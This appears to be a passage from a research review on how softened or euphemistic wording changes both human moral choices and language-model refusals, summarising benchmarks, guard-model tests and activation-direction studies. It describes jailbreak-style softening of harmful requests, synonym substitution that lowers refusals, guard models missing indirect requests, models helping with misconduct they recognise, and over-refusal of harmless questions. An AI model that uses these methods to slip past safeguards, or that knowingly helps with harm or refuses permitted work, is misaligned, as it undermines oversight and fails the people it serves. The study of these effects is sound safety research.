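
### Words for one's own choice

All of these participants were judging other people's actions. Bandura's theory is about the person who does the harm, so testing it requires an experiment in which participants act themselves.

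Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, used a version of the dictator game, a standard measure of generosity in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. Their version used real money and allowed only two outcomes. Either the decider kept 50 cents and the other participant got nothing, or the reverse. Because there were only two options, the researchers could vary the instructions by changing a single word, which was "steal", "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost", depending on the group. People in the "steal" group, for example, chose between "steal" and "don't steal".

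Of the 567 participants, 14.1% gave the money away. The share was 29.5% when the selfish option was called stealing and 5.0% when the generous option was called boosting. As with "torture", the largest effect came from one condemning word. "Steal" produced significantly more generosity than each of the other five words. Those five differed little among themselves, except that "boost" produced significantly less generosity than "take" and "demand".

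The experiment controls the facts better than the vignette studies do. The researchers excluded participants who failed either of two questions about who would get what, so everyone in the final sample understood the consequences. But "steal" implies that the money already belonged to the other person, while the instructions said only that 50 cents were available. Participants may also have read the word as a hint about what the experimenters wanted.

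Capraro and Vanzo explain the result by supposing that people weigh the morality of the two options against the cost of being generous. They asked 221 new participants how right or wrong each option was, converted the answers to a scale from −1 to 1, and calculated for each word:

polarization = moral rating of the generous option − moral rating of the selfish option

In an invented example, "don't steal" scores 0.8 and "steal" scores −0.9, a polarization of 1.7, while "boost" scores 0.4 and "don't boost" scores −0.1, a polarization of 0.5. On this account, people give up the money only when the polarization outweighs losing 50 cents, so more of them should do so under "steal". The measured polarizations followed a pattern very similar to the rates of generosity. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because there were only six words to compare and the people who rated the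 words did not play the game.

Earlier research on wording in economic games is much less consistent. Capraro and Vanzo review studies of the dictator game that compared "taking" from the other player with "giving" to them. Two found more generosity under "take", but five others did not reproduce the difference, and Capraro and Vanzo did not find one either. A slight change of tone may be too weak to affect what people do with their money.

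In games where both players choose, a game's name can also affect choices by changing what each player expects the other to do. People cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Wall Street Game". The effect disappeared when the players moved in turn, which suggests that it had come from these expectations. The dictator game avoids this problem because the other player cannot act.

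When keeping the money meant choosing "steal", 70.5% of people still kept it, compared with 95% when the word was "boost". The word changed the decisions of perhaps a quarter of the participants, and most would have kept the money either way. It is hard to say how this would carry over to serious harm. People may be less swayed by a mild label when they can see that someone will suffer, or they may rely on it more because they have more to excuse.

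The experiment also differs from the situations that interested Bandura. Capraro and Vanzo chose the labels, and no participant had colleagues who used the same label, a superior to take responsibility, or a reason to keep using the label afterwards.

Like the dictator, a chat model has to act on a description that someone else has written, but it helps with another person's act and gains nothing from it. The closest human comparison for a refusal test would be asking people to assist with a harm under a mild name, such as drafting the schedule for a "relocation", and none of these experiments did that.

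The experiments were also brief. Longer exposure might strengthen a euphemism's effect, as Cohn's experience among the strategists suggests, or weaken it, as Gusterson thought.

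## Refusal tests with the same request in softer and blunter words

Unlike the experiments on people, refusal tests count how often the recipient of a softened request helps with the harm.

### An early benchmark with technical wording

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *SORRY-Bench* from 440 unsafe requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and rewrote each request in 20 ways. Some rewrites changed only the style, for instance to slang or technical terms, while others used persuasion, ciphers or another language. The researchers tested more than 50 models and counted a response as compliance whenever it gave substantial help, even if it opened with an apology.

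Technical terms raised compliance by 8% to 19% in every model tested with them. This is the closest early evidence on clinical wording, but technical terms are not always milder than everyday words and can be more exact. Compliance may have risen simply because refusal training included few requests in technical language.

Technical vocabulary can also increase refusals when it sounds like an attack, even if the person using it is defending a network. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyzed requests from a sanctioned network-defense competition. Models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained security terms such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of equivalent requests without them.

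SORRY-Bench's results are now mostly of historical interest. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench* page marks the benchmark as saturated, and 8 of the 31 models in its sample responded to every item alike. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, audited the wording of other widely used benchmarks. They reported that removing the alarming wording greatly raised the average share of requests that ten models answered. It went from about 4% to 88% on both AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench.

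### One request at three levels of explicitness

Karne controlled more carefully what the rewording changed. The study used 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks: 193 from Aegis 2.0, 168 from HarmBench and 286 from StrongREJECT. Each request appeared at three levels of explicitness:

- **Indirect:** the request implies its aim without stating it.
- **Direct:** it names the act in flat, neutral words.
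- **Blunt:** it states the harmful aim outright, with nothing softened.

Karne kept each original request as the version for the wording level it already fitted, and Claude Opus 5 wrote the versions for the other two levels. Only 14 of the 647 originals were indirect, so the benchmarks had hardly tested indirect wording, and Claude Opus 5 wrote nearly all the indirect versions in the study.

Two judge models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then checked each set. They decided whether an answer to the rewritten request would also satisfy the original, and vice versa, and scored how explicit each version was from 1 to 10. Karne accepted a set only if both judges confirmed that the intent matched and each level scored at least two points above the one below it. Of the 647 sets, 242 needed more than one attempt.

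The human check matters more because one judge was also the model that wrote the versions. Two people read 100 of the sets in shuffled order. One found that all three versions made the same request in 97% of the sets, and the other found this in every set. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of the sets. But they put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The mismatches arose mostly because they often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The difference between indirect wording and the other two levels is therefore much better established than the difference between direct and blunt.

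Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that Claude refused to rewrite. Most of those 29 were about biology, so the results do not cover some of the most dangerous subjects.

The main test used Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and was repeated on a second open model, Qwen3-32B. A request counted as answered if any of the eight responses complied.

| Wording | Answered by Gemma-4-31B | Share of 647 | Answered by Qwen3-32B | Share of 647 |
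|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 340 | 52.6% | 482 | 74.5% |
| Direct | 71 | 11.0% | 114 | 17.6% |
| Blunt | 12 | 1.9% | 27 | 4.2% |

Karne describes Gemma's result as a 28-fold difference, which comes from dividing the top number by the bottom one:

340 ÷ 12 ≈ 28.3

The number of answered requests rose by a similar factor at each step, from 12 to 71 (about 5.9 times) between blunt and direct wording, and from 71 to 340 (about 4.8 times) between direct and indirect wording. In absolute terms, the second step was much larger, adding 269 answered requests compared with 59 for the first.

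The ratio depends heavily on its small denominator. If Gemma had answered 24 blunt requests instead of 12, the difference would have been 14-fold. Qwen answered more requests than Gemma at every level, including the blunt one, so its ratio is only about 18. The number of requests that Gemma never helped with in eight tries is more informative. It fell by roughly half, from 635 with blunt wording to 307 with indirect wording.

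The results also depend on the counting rule, under which a request counts as answered if any of its eight responses complies. At the indirect level, Gemma gave 647 × 8 = 5,176 responses. If each of the 340 answered requests drew one compliant response, only 6.6% of the responses complied, and if each drew eight, 52.6% did. The published counts don't show where in this range the true figure lies. The rule works for estimating the risk from a determined user who can keep asking, but it overstates the risk from someone who asks once.

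The pattern held in each of the three benchmarks. At the indirect level, the share of requests Gemma answered ranged from 37% for sexual content to 69% for fraud and other nonviolent crime.

The indirect level tests more than euphemism, because Karne's instructions for it also allowed hypothetical questions, fictional settings and innocent-sounding pretexts. A pretext, unlike a mild word, gives the model a false reason to help. The indirect versions were also longer, with a median of 46 tokens against 20 for the direct ones. So the study shows that these models respond to how openly a request states its aim, but not how much of the change is due to euphemism. It also can't isolate the effect of any single word, which Zhang and colleagues measured separately.

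### Is a softer request a milder one?

Karne grades the answers to indirect requests against the original request instead of the softened wording. This addresses the objection that an indirect request asks for less, so a model that answers it is behaving correctly. If the indirect version had asked for something milder, the answers should have fallen short of the original request.

Gemma often gave harmful answers to softly worded requests that it had refused in blunt wording. Of the 647 requests, it refused 344 when they were blunt but answered them at a softer level. For 297 of these 344 (86%), two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. Two people also read 200 of the answers beside the original requests, without knowing that the model might have seen a different wording. One said that all 198 answers they rated gave the user what the original request had asked for in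 usable form, and the other said this of 194 out of 200.

When a rewrite does make the request milder, the answer becomes milder too. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took 265 requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, that current models had refused on some tries and answered on others, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four tries. Jordan rewrote only harmless and controversial requests, and did not include a control that changed the words but kept the request the same. Karne's study comes closer to such a control, and Gemma's answers to the indirect versions were still harmful.

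Karne's reply is limited because the graders saw the original request and so knew what the sender wanted, while Gemma received only the soft wording. The same answer can satisfy two requests that different kinds of people tend to send. A blunt request rules out most innocent explanations, but an indirect one may come from a novelist, a worried parent or someone planning a crime, so a model that treats wording as evidence of intent should help with indirect requests more often.

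This defense works best when the information is useful to most people and dangerous in the hands of a few, and badly when the answer would do damage whoever received it. The graders' verdicts suggest that much of Gemma's output was harmful in anyone's hands, although seeing the original request may have made the answers look worse to them. A more direct test would show people only the soft version and ask them what its sender probably wants. Karne's annotators saw the three versions side by side, so their agreement that the intent was the same doesn't show what they would have inferred from the soft version alone.

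### What the model and its guards register

Karne also tested whether Gemma represented the softer versions as harmful, using a harmfulness direction built the same way as Zhao and colleagues'. Karne measured scores along this direction in standard deviations of the scores for 10,000 ordinary harmless requests. Only 1% of those requests scored above 2.1.

Indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1 on this scale, while those it answered averaged 1.2. For the 284 requests that Gemma refused in both blunter forms and answered only when indirect, the reading on this scale fell by 2.4 units between the direct and indirect versions, and the reading along the refusal direction fell by 5.0. About 24% of the answered indirect requests still scored above the 2.1 line, so Gemma apparently detected the harm in those cases and answered anyway. In most of the others, the softer wording lowered the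 reading to a level that is not unusual for harmless text.

The lower reading may not mean that Gemma understood less. A harmfulness direction comes from example requests, so it may partly measure how bluntly people phrase harmful requests. Karne's experiment on a guard model, Qwen3Guard, supports this. Karne calculated the average change in the guard's activations from indirect to blunt versions of requests, then added that change while the guard read other indirect requests, without altering their text. Among the indirect requests that Gemma had answered, the guard flagged 26% before this intervention and all of them after it. When Karne calculated the change entirely from harmless requests, the guard still flagged 96% and its internal harm reading rose by 3.8 units, so the guard was treating blunt phrasing itself as a sign of harm.

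Indirect phrasing also lowered performance on harmless requests in *Lost in the Request* (2026), which rewrote instructions in several styles for assistants that search and act on email. Performance dropped in all six combinations of model and system, and the drop was statistically significant in five. Some of the change in refusals may therefore come from a general difficulty working out what an indirect request is for. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma understood the softened requests well enough that its answers satisfied the original ones.

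Karne tested four guard models that read the text of the request, after setting each one to flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests. All four flagged fewer requests as the wording became softer. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones. Of the 344 requests that Gemma refused when blunt and answered when softer, the best guard missed 153 and the worst missed 321. Two probes trained on Gemma's activations, and a third monitor based on Gemma's harm reading, each missed between 259 and 270.

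Catching a request that the main model would refuse anyway adds no protection. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 4% of those it answered, so its overall benchmark score would overstate its usefulness. Combining two monitors helped little once Karne held the pair's false alarm rate at 1%, because the monitors tended to miss the same requests.

### Retraining a guard on every wording

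Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the other 197, which did not appear in training in any wording. Gemma had answered 105 of those 197 in their indirect form. Karne again set each retrained guard to flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests, so the comparison is fair on everyday traffic. Karne also measured false alarms on harmless requests in indirect wording and on 250 harmless questions that contain an alarming word.

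| What the guard trained on | Caught, of the 105 unseen requests | False alarms, indirect harmless wording | False alarms, harmless questions with an alarming word |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
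| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

In the third row, only the harmful requests in the training data included soft wording. The guard caught nearly every harmful request, but it also learned to treat indirect phrasing itself as a sign of danger. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data removed most of that error.

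As an invented example, suppose an operator's service receives 1,000 harmful requests of this kind and 100,000 harmless ones, all in indirect wording. The guard in the third row would flag 980 harmful requests and 16,100 harmless ones, so only about 6% of its alarms would be justified. The guard in the fourth row would flag 890 harmful requests and 1,100 harmless ones, so about 45% of its alarms would be justified.

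Over-refusal remains a problem. The original guard wrongly flagged 1 of the 250 harmless questions with alarming words, and the guard in the fourth row flagged about 24. The soft wordings did not cause this increase, because the guard trained only on the original harmful requests did even worse. The training in the last row halved the number of false flags, but the guard then caught fewer persuasively worded requests from benchmarks it had not seen. Karne repeated the main steps with Llama Guard 3 and found the same pattern with more over-refusal. After training on all wordings of harmful and harmless requests, that guard flagged 30% of the harmless questions with alarming words, and the additional measures reduced this to 13%.

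These results also indicate that the soft versions usually contain enough information to reveal the harm, even though a model sees only the soft wording. After retraining, a guard that never sees the original request caught 89% of the soft harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1.1% of harmless ones in similarly indirect wording.

However, the harmless requests were ordinary ones that people had sent to a chatbot, so the guard may have told the two groups apart largely by subject. Requests about a flood evacuation and a forced expulsion would be harder to tell apart. Karne tried adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, from the OR-Bench benchmark, to the training in the fourth row. On 24 unseen sets of harmful requests, the average share the guard caught fell from 55% to 44%, which was also its average before any retraining. The guard seems to have learned to treat indirect requests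 on sensitive subjects as safe.

Claude wrote the soft versions for both training and testing, so the guard may also have scored high partly because it learned Claude's way of softening a request. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the retraining in the fourth row raised the average share caught on the unseen benchmarks from 44% to 55%. Karne retrained only guards, so the study doesn't show whether the same data would make Gemma refuse soft requests more reliably.

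### Scientific misconduct: recognition without refusal

A request to massage a dataset may look like ordinary editing, which makes scientific misconduct a good subject for testing soft wording. Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026), in *SciIntBench*, wrote 270 scenarios about matters such as fabrication, plagiarism and peer review. Each has four versions that ask for misconduct, from most overt to most covert, and one that asks for legitimate help. They gave all 1,350 requests to 16 models released between 2024 and 2026, and the average refusal rate fell at every step:

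| Wording | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.4% |
| Overt | 55.5% |
| Covert | 45.4% |
| Most covert | 28.3% |

Newer models generally refused more often than older ones from the same company, but the gap between overt and covert wording remained. Refusals also varied with the user's apparent attitude. Among the most overt requests, models refused 90.5% of those from naive or misguided users, 76.2% of those stating explicit misconduct, and 71.6% of those presenting the misconduct as a shortcut under pressure. If models responded only to the seriousness of the request, they would have refused explicit misconduct most often.

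Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, tested whether models that help with misconduct fail to notice it. They asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether carrying out a request would violate research standards, and gave them the same request in a separate conversation. The models identified 91% of the most covert requests as misconduct but refused only 33% of them.

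With the most covert wording, models identified 91% of requests as misconduct but still carried out 66% of those, or about 60% of all requests with that wording (0.91 × 0.66 ≈ 0.60). Across all four wordings, the rate of compliance with requests that models had identified as misconduct ranged from 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 72.5% for GPT-4o.

These recognition figures are probably somewhat high. The models labeled over 90% of the improper requests as misconduct, but also about 25% of the legitimate ones, perhaps because asking about wrongdoing made them more likely to find it. They still distinguished the two kinds well. The more important limitation is that recognition and response were tested in separate conversations. A model can identify misconduct when asked about it, yet fail to check for it while drafting a methods section.

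Meguimtsop and Acuna tested which features of a request mattered by having a language model change one feature at a time. They chose 50 requests for each of four features. The model rewrote 160 of the 200, and its safeguards blocked the rest. Of the 160 rewrites, 116 passed checks that they had changed the intended feature and kept the other important ones. The tested models still recognized over 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct.

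| What the rewrite changed | Requests | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an instruction to a question about whether the act is acceptable | 32 | 52% | 88% |
| The request now states the facts that the text would hide | 32 | 49% | 65% |
| The request now states the user's personal motive | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| The stated goal changes from misleading others to improving the document | 13 | 44% | 41% |

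The jump from 52% to 88% occurred only with the first change. The average increase across all 116 requests was about 17 percentage points. The fall in the last row is within the margin of error, and that row's 13 requests are too few to say much about it.

The largest effect came from asking for a judgment instead of a piece of work, not from making the wording harsher. A model that replies "no, this would mislead readers" gives no help with the misconduct, so its reply presumably counts as a refusal. The 88% is therefore closer to the rate at which the models disapprove, and the 52% to the rate at which the same models decline to act.

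The second change is more informative about softened wording. Stating the concealed facts raised refusals by 16 points, even though the models recognized nearly all of the requests as misconduct. This fits Orwell's idea that vague language works by leaving out detail. But the added facts revealed a hidden harm and also made the misconduct harder to mistake for routine editing. They may have affected both whether the model recognized the misconduct and how strongly the request called for a refusal.

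In a further experiment, Meguimtsop and Acuna used the system prompt, the instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message, to make each model state whether fulfilling a request would assist misconduct before responding to it. Refusals of the most covert requests rose from 33% to 76% with this instruction and to 71% with a reminder of ten research principles. Across all the misconduct requests, refusals rose from 58% to 87% with the first instruction and to 86% with the second. False refusals of legitimate requests rose less, from 2% to 6% with the first and to 4% with the second.

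This suggests that many of the models had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it until told to. The benefit varied widely. Stating the assessment first raised DeepSeek-V3.2's refusal rate on the most covert requests from 8.5% to 86%, but Llama 4 Maverick's only from 5.6% to 31.1%. In a model like Llama, noticing a problem seems only weakly connected to refusing, even when both happen in the same conversation.

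The misconduct results seem to conflict with Karne's, where softer wording lowered the model's internal reading of harm, but the two methods measure different things. A direct question prompts the model to look for wrongdoing, while the internal reading measures what it registers without that prompt. Gemma may be able to name the harm in an indirect request when asked, which Karne did not test. The subjects also differ. Research misconduct breaks professional rules, while most of Karne's requests concern violence, crime or abuse.

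*TenetBench* (2026) tests models in Russian against professional codes of ethics. Some of its requests ask for a text that leaves out something it ought to contain. The paper concludes that these requests look like ordinary editing and that weaker models don't recognize the omission as a breach of ethics. Telling such a model to assess the request first would probably do little good, because its assessment would often be wrong.

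### Official euphemisms remain untested

No published study appears to have compared the leading 2026 models' refusals of harmful requests worded in bureaucratic, clinical or military euphemism with their refusals of the same requests in blunt words. Karne's indirect versions mix some euphemism with other devices, and the covert requests about misconduct mostly use the everyday language of academic work. Benchmarks for military vocabulary exist, but they do not show how models respond when a harmful request uses an official phrase.

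In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, claims of legal authority increased refusals. To see whether this depended on the exact phrasing, the researchers reworded the lawyer and supreme-court claims and repeated the test on requests about sexual content. Refusals still increased, and in one model, Apertus, the reworded lawyer's claim raised them from 34 to 57. Official language can therefore make a small model more cautious. But those claims were about who was asking and did not soften the request itself, so they are only indirect evidence about a euphemism like "special treatment".

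*Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) tested whether models would produce softened wording themselves. In one scenario, a user pressed the model over several turns to remove the word "genocide" from the opening of a summary about Srebrenica and to present the matter as an open question. Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys there in 1995, and international courts have ruled that the killings were genocide. Under this kind of pressure across the study's scenarios, the failure rate rose from 20% to 87% for both Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 13% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini. The user named the atrocity openly in these conversations, so the models that agreed to blur it were giving way to pressure and had not been deceived by a euphemism.

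A direct test would request the same office document, such as a transport schedule, in blunt words, in a famous euphemism and in a new official phrase. Each version would need to state the same facts about force and consent, and be paired with an innocent request in the same vocabulary. Researchers would also have to ask the model separately what the document was for.

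## How much a single word changes refusal

Karne reworded whole requests, so the results can't show the effect of any single word. The earliest evidence about single words comes from harmless requests that contain an alarming word, where a refusal is plainly a mistake.

### Harmless questions with alarming words

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless questions by hand that resemble harmful ones. Some use a violent word in an innocent sense, while others ask about violence in a video game or about a historical event. The researchers then made 200 harmful questions by changing the harmless ones as little as possible, for example from killing a Python process to killing a person.

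With its original system prompt, Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and another 22% in part. It refused outright 8 of the 25 questions about history, which include one about the Trail of Tears, the forced removal of Native American nations in the 1830s. GPT-4 refused 6% of the harmless questions outright, mostly ones about the private details of fictional characters, and fully answered only one of the harmful ones. A small Mistral model refused almost none of the harmless questions but answered most of the harmful ones.

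Röttger and colleagues blame what they call lexical overfitting, in which safety training taught the models to react to words such as "killing" instead of the user's intent. They could not check this because Meta and Mistral had not published their training data.

XSTest soon became too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) noted in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of XSTest's harmless questions properly. They automatically built a larger test of 80,000 requests. One model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into five harmless ones that looked likely to trigger a refusal, and a panel of three other models discarded any that still seemed harmful.

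The researchers also selected about 1,000 hard prompts that several leading models had refused, so high refusal rates on that subset partly reflect how it was chosen. But the rates varied widely between models. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%, while Llama 2 70B refused 96% and Llama 3.1 70B only 3%.

These models are all old now, but newly trained ones can still have the problem. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) paired each of 150 harmful requests with a harmless one that kept the same sensitive vocabulary. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with standard safety training refused 148 of the harmful requests (98.67%) and 142 of the harmless ones (94.67%). The harmless requests were written with a method that is also part of the paper's proposed fix, so they may be harder than what ordinary users write.

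### One refusal direction, then several

These benchmarks show that wording matters, but they don't measure the effect of each word. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single activation direction controls refusal. If so, researchers can estimate each word's effect by measuring how far it moves a model's activations along that direction.

Later work complicated that finding. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found the same separation in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, where the two directions had a similarity of 0.16. In the same paper, pushing activations along the harm direction changed a Qwen model's judgments, but a similar result in a Llama model disappeared under a stricter control. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues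 argued in 2025 that whole families of directions can produce refusal.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed refusal directions for 11 groups of requests, including unsafe, incomplete and impossible ones. In one Gemma model, the directions were typically only moderately similar, at 0.4 to 0.6. But strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused. A single direction can therefore be a useful gauge of whether a model will refuse, even though it is not the whole mechanism.

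### Adding a word and replacing a word

Zhang and colleagues used such a gauge to study individual words. They tested eight open-weight models: five sizes of Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, and small models from the Llama, Gemma and Phi families. A judge model counted an answer as a refusal if it said the model would not or could not do what the user asked, even if the model then helped. A lower refusal rate in this study can therefore reflect fewer such statements as well as more help.

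Researchers added one unrelated harm word, such as "bomb" or "hack", to the end of each of 130 harmful requests that all eight models they tested had answered at least some of the time. Refusal rates rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. Qwen3.5-4B could often identify the added word when asked in a separate conversation, but its refusal rate still rose by 33 points on the requests where it reliably did so.

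These refusals are not obviously wrong, because "bomb" at the end of a garbled request could be part of what the user wants. In a related test on harmless requests, models interpreted the added word that way in 98.6% of refusals.

Replacing a word is closer to what a euphemism does. The researchers took harmless OR-Bench requests that the models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that has no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that has little effect on the model changed refusals by at most 2 points.

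Some of that drop came from changes in meaning. Zhang and colleagues later used two other models to check whether each edited request still asked for the same thing. GPT-6 Luna classified 61% of the synonym replacements as equivalent and Claude Haiku 5.5 classified 79% as equivalent, but no human checked the meanings. Among the replacements that GPT-6 Luna accepted, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points, which is the better estimate of the effect of connotation alone.

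The researchers treated phrases such as "without getting caught" separately. Deleting them lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points, but the judges said that only 7% to 13% of the edited requests still asked for the same thing. The drop in refusals therefore mostly reflects a change in what was requested.

### Ranking 71,583 words

To measure the effect of any word, Zhang and colleagues first had to find what harm words have in common inside a model:

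1. They paired each of 24 harm words with a neutral word of matched length, such as "bomb" with "garden".
2. They added each word of a pair to the same request and recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer.
3. They subtracted the activations for the neutral version from those for the harm version. This canceled whatever the two versions shared, including the request itself and the oddity of a stray word.
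4. They repeated this with 96 requests and averaged the 96 × 24 = 2,304 differences. The average is the shared direction.

Each difference can then be split into four parts:

difference = shared direction + effect of the request + effect of the word + remainder

In Qwen3.5-4B these parts made up 30%, 32%, 15% and 23% of the total, measured by squared size. The shared part was twice as large as the part specific to each word, so different harm words affected the model in much the same way.

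The researchers tested the direction on requests and words they had not used to calculate it. The shift pointed the expected way in 95% of cases, and larger shifts generally came with larger rises in refusals. In all eight models, pushing the activations along the direction raised refusals, and pushing them the opposite way lowered refusals. Random directions of the same size changed refusals by at most 2 points.

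They then added each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, and scored each word by how far it moved the activations along the direction on average. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crime scored highest, and "bomb" ranked above 97% of the vocabulary. Scores computed separately on two halves of the requests put the words in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 means identical order.

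But the ranking depends on the kind of request. When the researchers used ordinary harmless requests that the model almost never refused, the new ranking correlated at only 0.32 with the old one, and "bomb" fell to the 70th percentile.

The main test of the ranking was whether it could predict refusals. For each of the eight models, the researchers drew 40 words from all parts of that model's own ranking and added them to new requests that the model refused about half the time. In Qwen3.5-4B, the lowest-scoring words reduced refusals by 16.5 points and the highest-scoring words increased them by 36.7. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect was 0.92 in this model and between 0.54 and 0.96 in the other seven.

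The models' rankings partly differ. Of the roughly 700 words in each model's top 1%, only 60 were shared by all eight models. One model may therefore refuse a phrase that another accepts.

In the last test, the researchers replaced the highest-scoring word in each harmless request with the lowest-scoring synonym that a drafting model generated. The table shows the share of answers that were refusals.

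| Model | Original request | Highest-scoring word replaced | Inert word replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.1% | 18.6% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.9% | 38.3% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.9% | 65.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.7% | 70.5% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.7% | 61.0% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% | 7.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 87.9% | 61.8% | 85.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.1% | 27.7% | 44.8% |

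Every model still refused more than half of the requests it had refused before the word was replaced. These edits also changed the meaning more than the earlier ones did, and GPT-6 Luna judged only 33% of them to be the same request. One likely reason is that the synonym least likely to trigger a refusal is often the vaguest about the act, as "relocate" is vaguer than "expel".

Substituting a random harmless synonym lowered refusals by 4 to 24 points, and choosing the lowest-scoring synonym instead lowered them by only another 2 to 8. In the Ohio University experiments on interrogation, people's reactions similarly depended on whether they read "torture" and hardly on which milder label replaced it.

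An alarming word seems to shift a judgment that also takes the rest of the sentence into account. "Kill" was often the highest-scoring word in both the harmless and the harmful questions of XSTest, yet a randomly chosen harmful question scored higher along the direction than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 94% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with simple keyword matching.

### Official-sounding words

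Before they had the ranking, Zhang and colleagues guessed which words might lower refusals. They chose 24 words in six groups, suggesting authorization, professional work, containment, defense, education or fiction. None of the groups reliably lowered refusals. Fiction words lowered them most, by 2.9 points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 9.1 points to a rise of 3.1. Containment words raised refusals by 7.5 points.

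The method could detect a reduction, since ten words from the bottom of the ranking lowered refusals of harmful requests by about 19 points on average, but those words have nothing to do with institutions or official duties.

This counts against the claim that an official tone is enough to get a harmful request past a model. If the tone itself lowered refusals, words suggesting authorization or professional work should have had some effect. The claims of legal authority that made small models refuse more often are further evidence against it. Both sets of results fit a simpler explanation, that a euphemism lowers refusals mainly because it removes the blunt word. If so, replacing "expel" with "relocate" would work about as well as replacing it with any other verb that doesn't suggest harm, whether or not that verb sounds official.

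The test does not settle the matter, because one word at the end of a request does not set its tone, and a whole memo in administrative language might have an effect that no single word does. Each group averaged only four words, the researchers added them without removing any blunt ones, and they tested only one small model.

In the tests on harmful requests, the highest-scoring word usually named the harm itself, and for about a quarter of the requests the drafting model found no word that kept the meaning without suggesting harm. Official euphemisms avoid this problem by relying on an agreed meaning. "Special treatment" does not ordinarily mean murder, so it could replace that word only for readers who knew the code.

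Where a word could be replaced, refusals of harmful requests fell by 8 to 23 points. Among the edits that GPT-6 Luna labeled as the same request, refusals fell by 1 to 11 points. The share of answers that a separate classifier labeled harmful rose by at most 4 points. This means much of the drop in refusals did not lead to harmful help. These effects are far smaller than those Karne found by rewording whole requests, but the two studies used different models and counting rules.

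Zhang and colleagues tested none of the leading models, which are probably much larger than these eight, so it is unclear how the results carry over to them. Within the Qwen family, the effect of adding a harm word grew from 10 points in the smallest model to 49 in the largest, while the effect of replacing a word in a harmful request shrank from 20 points in the 2-billion-parameter model to 8 in the 27-billion one. Larger models may be just as easily pushed to refuse by adding a harm word but harder to get to comply by removing one, though five models from one developer are weak evidence for a trend.

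### What fewer false refusals cost

Developers could respond by making models less sensitive to words, but Cui and colleagues found that models that refused fewer harmless requests also tended to refuse fewer harmful ones. Across the 32 models they tested, the rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed this pattern as OpenAI updated it. An early version refused 57% of the hard subset of harmless requests. A later version refused 13% of them, but only 62% of the harmful requests.

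The same trade-off appears inside a single model. Zhang and colleagues weakened Qwen3.5-4B's reaction to harm words by different amounts. At the strongest setting, refusals of hard harmless requests fell from 88.6% to 67.1%, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 98.6% to 94.5%. Mistaken refusals fell by more percentage points than correct ones (21.5 versus 4.1), but the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose almost fourfold, from 1.4% to 5.5%.

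Changing the training data has a similar effect. Xue and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests, mixing in one of two kinds of harmless examples. With about 22,000 ordinary examples, a Llama model refused nearly all of the hard harmless requests from OR-Bench and 96% of a set of school math problems. With 248 examples made by removing the harm from the harmful training requests, it refused 59% of the OR-Bench requests and 1% of the math problems, but it answered 8% of the harmful requests on SORRY-Bench, up from 1.4%.

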